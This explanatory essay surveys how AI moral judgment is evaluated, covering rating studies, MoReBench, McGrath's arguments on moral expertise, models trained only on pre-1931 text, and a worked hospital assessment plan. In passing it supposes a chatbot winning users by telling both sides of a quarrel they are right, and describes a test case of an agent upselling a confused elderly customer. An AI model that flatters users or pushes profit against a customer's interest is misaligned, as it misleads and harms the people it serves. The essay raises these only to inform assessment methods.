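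How closely a model seems to match human moral judgment also depends on the measure. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predicted how people would rate 60 actions. Their predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them for 52 of the 60 actions. The models tended to rate good actions higher than people did and bad actions lower. If people rate three actions 2, 4 and 6 and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is perfect, although two of the three ratings differ.

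A model can also match people's verdicts but give different reasons for them. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 short moral cases from an existing benchmark and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time. Pairs of people agreed 88 per cent of the time, so by this standard the models did about as well as anyone could expect.

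For three of the five types of case, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Where they could choose several, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons both chose by the number at least one chose. If one person chooses harm and disrespect and another chooses harm and injustice, the overlap is one third.

| Type of reason | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
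|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why a claim is fair or unfair (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The last column also includes four smaller open models, which lowers its values if those models resembled people less. People and models chose different reasons, as the paper's title suggests, but two people often did too. The clearer difference is that the leading models resembled one another more than people resembled one another, which fits the correlated errors of AI judges in other fields. These are also only the reasons the models stated, and none of the 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* checked whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict.

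### Ratings against an ethicist's column

Researchers can test moral advice without supplying the right verdict by asking people to rate it without knowing who wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults did this with moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students, and rated GPT-4's more highly. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes such results to the models' writing style.

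*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

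The experiment left open whether the raters were responding to style, and whether GPT-4o had seen some of the columns in training. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with both problems by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release. They also recruited raters who knew more about ethical decisions, including MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy.

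When raters scored one piece of advice at a time for usefulness, GPT-4 and Appiah differed by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. When raters had to pick between the two, they chose GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. Lay people chose it 59.6 per cent of the time, MBA students 51.3 per cent and experts 55.5 per cent. Only 17 experts took part, so their result is compatible with a clear preference for either GPT-4 or Appiah.

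In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues tested whether labelling advice as human or AI changed people's preferences. One group saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6 per cent of their answers favoured getting advice from a human expert rather than ChatGPT. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources and chose the human's 53.2 per cent of the time. A third group read the same advice without the sources and chose the human's 46.3 per cent of the time. Showing the sources therefore raised the human's share by about seven percentage points. The larger gaps between the first group and the other two are harder to interpret, because the first group said whom they would ask and the others said which advice was more useful.

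These ratings measure how useful or trustworthy readers find a piece of advice, which depends partly on whether they already agree with it. The Decoder reports that in an earlier part of Dillion's research, raters agreed with the model's verdicts more often than with other people's. A model whose verdicts are close to average opinion will please more raters than most individuals, just as a model came closer than real judges to the average sentence. Such a model could be rated above Appiah on a dilemma where he had seen something that most readers miss.

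### Grading the reasoning

Moral competence means reaching acceptable moral verdicts for good reasons, so a system that only produces acceptable verdicts may not have it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) draw a comparison with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. They therefore divided moral reasoning into five tasks: noticing the relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and recognising what further information would help.

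In the first experiment, six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published cases, and 590 raters compared the answers in pairs. The models did at least as well as the people on all five tasks. The second experiment used 12 new cases containing irrelevant details, and added answers from professional philosophers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than ordinary people at noticing what mattered. Claude's deficit implies that raters would choose its answer over an ordinary person's about 41 per cent of the time.

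The comparison slightly favoured people, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any task. But the 586 raters in this experiment were also members of the public, so either the philosophers had no advantage on these cases or the raters couldn't recognise it.

MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, relies on philosophers more directly. They wrote weighted criteria for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether an answer considers a particular person's interests. An AI judge then checks which criteria a model's answer meets. Leading models have scored roughly 60 to 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores are misleadingly low, because a good answer needn't mention every consideration that a philosopher can list. For 100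 dilemmas, they asked models to write their own criteria and checked how much of the philosophers' lists these covered.

| Model | Score for its own list | Score for its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

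Every model did much better at writing lists. But three small models wrote lists about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, or better, although their answers to the dilemmas were far worse. Listing considerations therefore seems to test knowledge that even weak models have, and is weak evidence of whether a model can use it. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a sound answer is a different ability.

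They also found that for every consideration that appeared only in the philosophers' lists, 2.26 appeared only in the models' lists. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which considerations were missing, and its own lists had the highest ratio, at 4.44 against 2.88 for the runner-up. GPT-5.4 may be good at the task, or it may recognise its own phrasing. Zhu and Lazar's strongest criticism of MoReBench is that 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. When they rewrote the lists to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average. General criteria are easier to meet, though, so even a poor answer would probably score higher.

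Lazar, who also worked on the 2025 experiments, has since helped to test their result about irrelevant details on a larger scale. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models name the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as an unrelated emotional story. The distractions often changed how many features a model named, but the content of its list stayed similar. This doesn't show that the lists are right. Zhu and Lazar cite earlier research by Shaw and colleagues, who found that the same stories could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent. If both results hold for the same models, a model can notice much the same features each time and still reach a different verdict.

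## Which methods carry over to AI moral judgment

Tests like these can reveal faults in a model's moral judgment, but someone deciding whether to take its advice also wants to know whether it judges better than she does. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we can't find this out even about other people.

### McGrath's missing check

Suppose two people disagree about a contested moral question such as abortion, and neither has more reason to suspect the other of a mistake than to suspect himself. McGrath thinks neither of them knows the answer. People disagree about evolution too, but a layman can side with the biologists. McGrath thinks he can't do the same in ethics. According to *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014), her reasons are that we have no "independent check" on who gets moral questions right, and that the philosophers who have studied them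 longest still disagree.

In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, McGrath says that anyone can check a cobbler by looking at his shoes. To choose between the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard, we have to use our own moral judgment, which is not an independent check. Her *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents this as a puzzle for people who believe in objective moral facts. If such facts exist, some people should know them better than others, yet it seems odd for a man to believe that eating meat is wrong only because his wife says so. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the oddness to our assumption that other people are our moral equals, since deferring to an equal is odd on any subject. If so, deferring to an AI would stop seeming odd once we had reason to think it a better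 judge, but we would still need a way to find out whether it was.

King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replied that we often have more reason to suspect our opponents than ourselves. Abolitionists, for example, could see that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' judgment. McGrath accepted the example but asked whether any controversy today is so one-sided. Sherman thinks some are, and looks for other signs of error: refusing to consider that one might be wrong, resisting a change because it is a change, and making well-known mistakes in reasoning. Someone can notice these signs without knowing the right answer.

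An assessor can look for the same signs in a model. The company that uses it has financial interests too, so she can check whether its verdicts change when profits are at stake. Libert and colleagues included a case where a customer-service agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. A model that shows no such bias may still be wrong, so finding bias can lower our trust in a judge much more than finding none can raise it.

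Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, suggests treating experts as advisers instead of authorities. An authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons, so a churchgoer who treats her pastor as a moral authority has to believe him if he says that women are morally inferior to men. If she treats him as an adviser, she can weigh what he says against everything else she knows. But a person with poor judgment may weigh advice badly. Someone who seldom notices sexism would do better to take the word of a colleague who is good at noticing it, provided he knows that she is. As long as nobody can show that a model has good moral judgment, it is safer to treat it as an adviser.

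### Repeated cases and hidden details

Repeating a case tests a judge fairly only if the judge can't remember the first answer, which is easier to ensure with a model than with a person. A model can also be tested many more times. Libert and colleagues collected 10,500 answers from each model, and no magistrate would agree to judge that many burglary cases.

The results apply only to the model in the set-up that the assessor tested. Libert and colleagues report that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, could move violation rates by up to 48 percentage points. So a bank that tests a model in an ordinary chat window has not tested the agent that will open accounts for its customers. The method carries over if the assessor tests the model in the set-up where it will be used, but it can only reveal faults. It can't show that a model's judgment is sound,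 because a model with a consistent prejudice will pass.

Blinding works if the hidden detail has no bearing on the right verdict. An assessor can change a tenant's nationality in a written case and show the same model both versions, whereas a person shown both would notice the change. The method carries over well, but the assessor will find only the prejudices she thinks to test for.

Both methods need new cases, though. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers in their survey used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training along with other people's verdicts.

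### Agreement and popularity

Agreement between judges is good evidence only if their mistakes have different causes, and AI models' mistakes often have the same causes. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes modern models as "all closely related to one another", because they learned from the web either directly or through text that other models had written. Five models that call a lie harmless may all have learned that from the same few thousand web pages. Checking for agreement therefore carries over only weakly to AI moral judgment. Disagreement between models is more useful because it picks out cases that people should look at.

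Agreement with people is also an imperfect test, because most people can be wrong. Sherman discusses the philosopher Killoren's claim that most people in history probably found slavery acceptable. Sherman isn't sure, partly because the surviving writing mostly records the views of the powerful, who gained most from slavery. But if Killoren is right, an assessor who went by the majority of all opinions ever held would have marked the abolitionists down. The written record that models learn from also contains more by slave-owners than by slaves.

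Citations are evidence of quality if the people who cite know the subject and choose for themselves. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is its number of users, but that is not good evidence of moral judgment. People may choose a chatbot for its price or because it came with their phone, and a model can gain users by telling both sides in a quarrel that they are right. Popular models also write text that later models learn from, so their verdicts can appear in rivals' answers.

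### Panels as a higher court

When a higher court reverses a ruling, that is evidence the lower court made a mistake, if the higher court judges better. No such court exists for moral questions, but an assessor could convene a panel of ethicists or ordinary citizens to review the AI's judgments.

Ethicists are good at spotting fallacies and know the main theories, two of the qualities that Singer expects of a moral expert. McGrath objects that undergraduates who had paid attention in an introductory course would meet Singer's criteria, and that professors who meet them fully still disagree. In the survey that Bina and colleagues report, almost half of the philosophers who responded thought philosophers had both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right in particular situations. But the order in which ethicists read two cases affects their verdicts about as much as it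 affects other people's, so they are better placed to reject a model's argument than to reject its values.

Citizens have experience that philosophers may lack, and they have to live with the decisions. This gives them a good claim to the last word on what an AI system may do, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Letting either panel reverse a model's decisions is therefore more a way to control the model than to measure its judgment.

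An assessor can send the same random sample of a model's verdicts to two panels that work separately. If the panels disagree with each other on a fifth of the cases, and the model disagrees with each panel on a fifth, the model agrees with the panels as often as they agree with each other. The model's most likely mistakes are the cases where both panels reject its answer for the same reason.

### Later opinion and AI's influence on it

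A judge whose minority view later prevails deserves credit if later judges tend to judge better than earlier ones and she didn't persuade them herself. Jeremy Bentham was early to argue for protecting animals, and John Stuart Mill for women's equality. McGrath agreed with her interviewers that such successes count in favour of utilitarianism, but wanted to compare them with the record of other schools of moral philosophy.

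Checking judgments against later opinion works poorly for AI. Companies replace their models long before moral opinion has time to change. Old controversies can't stand in for new ones, because a model's training data includes how they ended. A model asked whether women should vote will agree with today's readers because it was trained on what they write.

The models may also help to shape the public opinion later used to judge them. Suppose 40 per cent of people share a model's view on a question, and each year its advice persuades 2 per cent of those who don't. After 20 years, 60 per cent will share it. The model will seem to have predicted the shift in opinion, although nobody has found a new argument.

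Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry that AI could make mistaken moral beliefs permanent, because it learns today's values from people and teaches them back. They simulated this loop by having an AI system learn from a model that stands in for people, then having that model learn from the AI's answers. They measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better.

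Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) also warn in *Rage against the authority machines* that people who let a machine settle their moral questions may get worse at settling them, just as people who rely on GPS lose some of their sense of direction. People who lost this moral skill would then be worse at judging the machine.

An assessor can reduce the problem by recording a model's verdicts on new controversies and keeping them secret. But other models will give people much the same advice in the meantime, so she should also make comparisons with countries where few people use AI. Later vindication comes too slowly to help anyone choose a model now, and it becomes weaker evidence as more people take advice from AI.

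### Models that have read nothing after 1930

One partial remedy is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, so that it can't know how later controversies ended. Telling a modern model to pretend it is living in an earlier period is not enough. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose didn't make it write in period style. After further training on such prose, its output fooled an automated judge, but people could still tell it from real historical text.

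Several models of the stricter kind now exist, including TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B. Levine and colleagues built one of the largest, talkie, from 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war. But Levine and colleagues found that some later facts had leaked in, including details of that war and of the United Nations. They also used modern Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, so its conversational style, and perhaps its moral judgments, are partly modern.

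*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) gave talkie twelve moral questions adapted from old opinion polls. One, from 1936, asked whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her. An assessor could use such questions to test a way of reasoning. She would ask talkie for its verdict directly, then ask again after having it consider the wife's point of view. If the extra step moved its answers towards views that most people came to hold much later, and did so on many questions, that would be some evidence that the step helps.

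She would learn nothing directly about today's models, and she would still be assuming that later opinion is better. The answers talkie gives also don't show what most people thought in 1930. Yakura and colleagues stress that they reflect an incomplete written record.

Yakura and colleagues' main experiment is better evidence of AI's influence on moral opinion. They had 240 British and American adults predict and discuss the moral views of either talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes. Before and after the session, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale of 1 to 7. The talkie group's rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66, and the GPT-5.5 group's from 5.54 to 5.39. The question was about the past, not about right and wrong. Participants also gave the second rating straight after the session, so the change may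 not last.

### Checking facts and results

An outside check can test only the factual part of a moral verdict. Bina and colleagues quote this argument: Senator Barney accepts bribes, anyone who accepts bribes deserves punishment, so Barney deserves punishment. An investigator can use bank records to find out whether Barney took bribes, but not whether bribery deserves punishment.

The factual part of a moral judgment can matter a great deal. Sherman points out that false beliefs about race helped support American slavery, and that people could have refuted them without settling any moral question. Outside checks therefore carry over fully to a model's factual claims, but they don't test its values.

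Moral advice has no agreed results like the wins that persuaded Go players, though McGrath thinks the difference is one of degree. She suggests that unrest in a society is some evidence that it is unjust. On a smaller scale, an assessor could follow people who took a model's advice and see whether their lives went better than those of similar people who didn't. This would expose advice that wrecks families. But good advice sometimes leaves the person who takes it much worse off, as when a nurse reports a colleague and loses her job.

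McGrath's other substitute is a personal track record. If you have often disagreed with a friend and later come to agree with her, you have a reason to trust her the next time. This is less reliable for AI, because a fluent model can also persuade people of views that are wrong.

An assessor could control for fluency by giving some readers the model's reasons for its verdict and others equally polished reasons for the opposite verdict. If 30 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the second change their minds, the readers are responding to the polish. If the figures are 30 and 10 per cent, the model's side probably has the better arguments, at least in these readers' eyes. Landes and colleagues think an adviser should in any case show people something they can see for themselves, as when someone points out of the window instead of announcing that it is raining.

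### Two hundred cases for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model could advise doctors who now take moral questions to its ethics committee. Its staff write 200 new cases. Forty are clear because hardly anyone would defend one of the options, such as operating on a competent adult who has refused. Sixty depend on a fact that somebody can check, such as a patient's chance of speaking again. The other 100 are contested.

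The assessor gives the model each case in five forms: the original, an exact repeat, a rewording, one that changes the patient's nationality, and one that changes something important, such as whether the patient refused. She runs each form ten times, for 10,000 answers in total, and takes the most common verdict on each form as the model's verdict. The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | What the hospital could conclude | What it could not conclude |
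|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | No unacceptable verdicts in 40 | Such failures are probably rarer than 1 in 14 | That the model handles hard cases well |
| Same case again | 8 of 200 verdicts change | Chance alone changes about 4% | That the stable verdicts are right |
| Rewording | 30 of 200 change | Wording decides about 22 verdicts | That the other verdicts are right |
| Different nationality | 9 of 200 change | No sign of this prejudice | That the model has no other prejudices |
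| Important change, clear cases | 36 of 40 change as they should | The model missed a decisive fact four times | That it weighs such facts well in contested cases |
| Factual premises | 9 of 60 are false, and correcting them changes 6 verdicts | Six verdicts rested on mistakes | That the values behind the rest are sound |
| Two other models | All three agree on 85 of 100 contested cases | The other 15 need a closer look | That the 85 are right |
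| Two panels | They reject 8 and 9 of 50 contested answers, with 5 in common | Those five answers probably have a real fault | That the panels' own values are right |

The test uses 40 clear cases because a model that fails 7 per cent of such cases would get through all 40 without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time. The hospital might not accept even a 1 per cent failure rate, and ruling that out with the same confidence would take about 300 clear cases without a failure.

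If the panels picked answers to reject at random, their rejections of the model's answers would overlap on about 1.4 cases, so an overlap of five suggests that they share a standard. The panels also read the ethics committee's answers to the same 50 cases, without knowing which answers came from the model. Suppose they reject 10 and 11 of the committee's answers. The model's record then looks slightly better, but with only 50 cases, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

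Given these results, the hospital should not let doctors rely on the model alone. Somebody has to check its facts. Doctors should ask it each question in more than one wording and take the case to the committee if the answer changes. The assessor should also store the 100 contested verdicts without publishing them, so that someone can compare them with medical opinion in ten years.

If a second model did equally well on every test but gave different verdicts on 20 of the contested cases, the committee could not use the plan to tell which model was the better judge. It would have to read both models' reasons and decide which it found more convincing, as it does when two of its members disagree.
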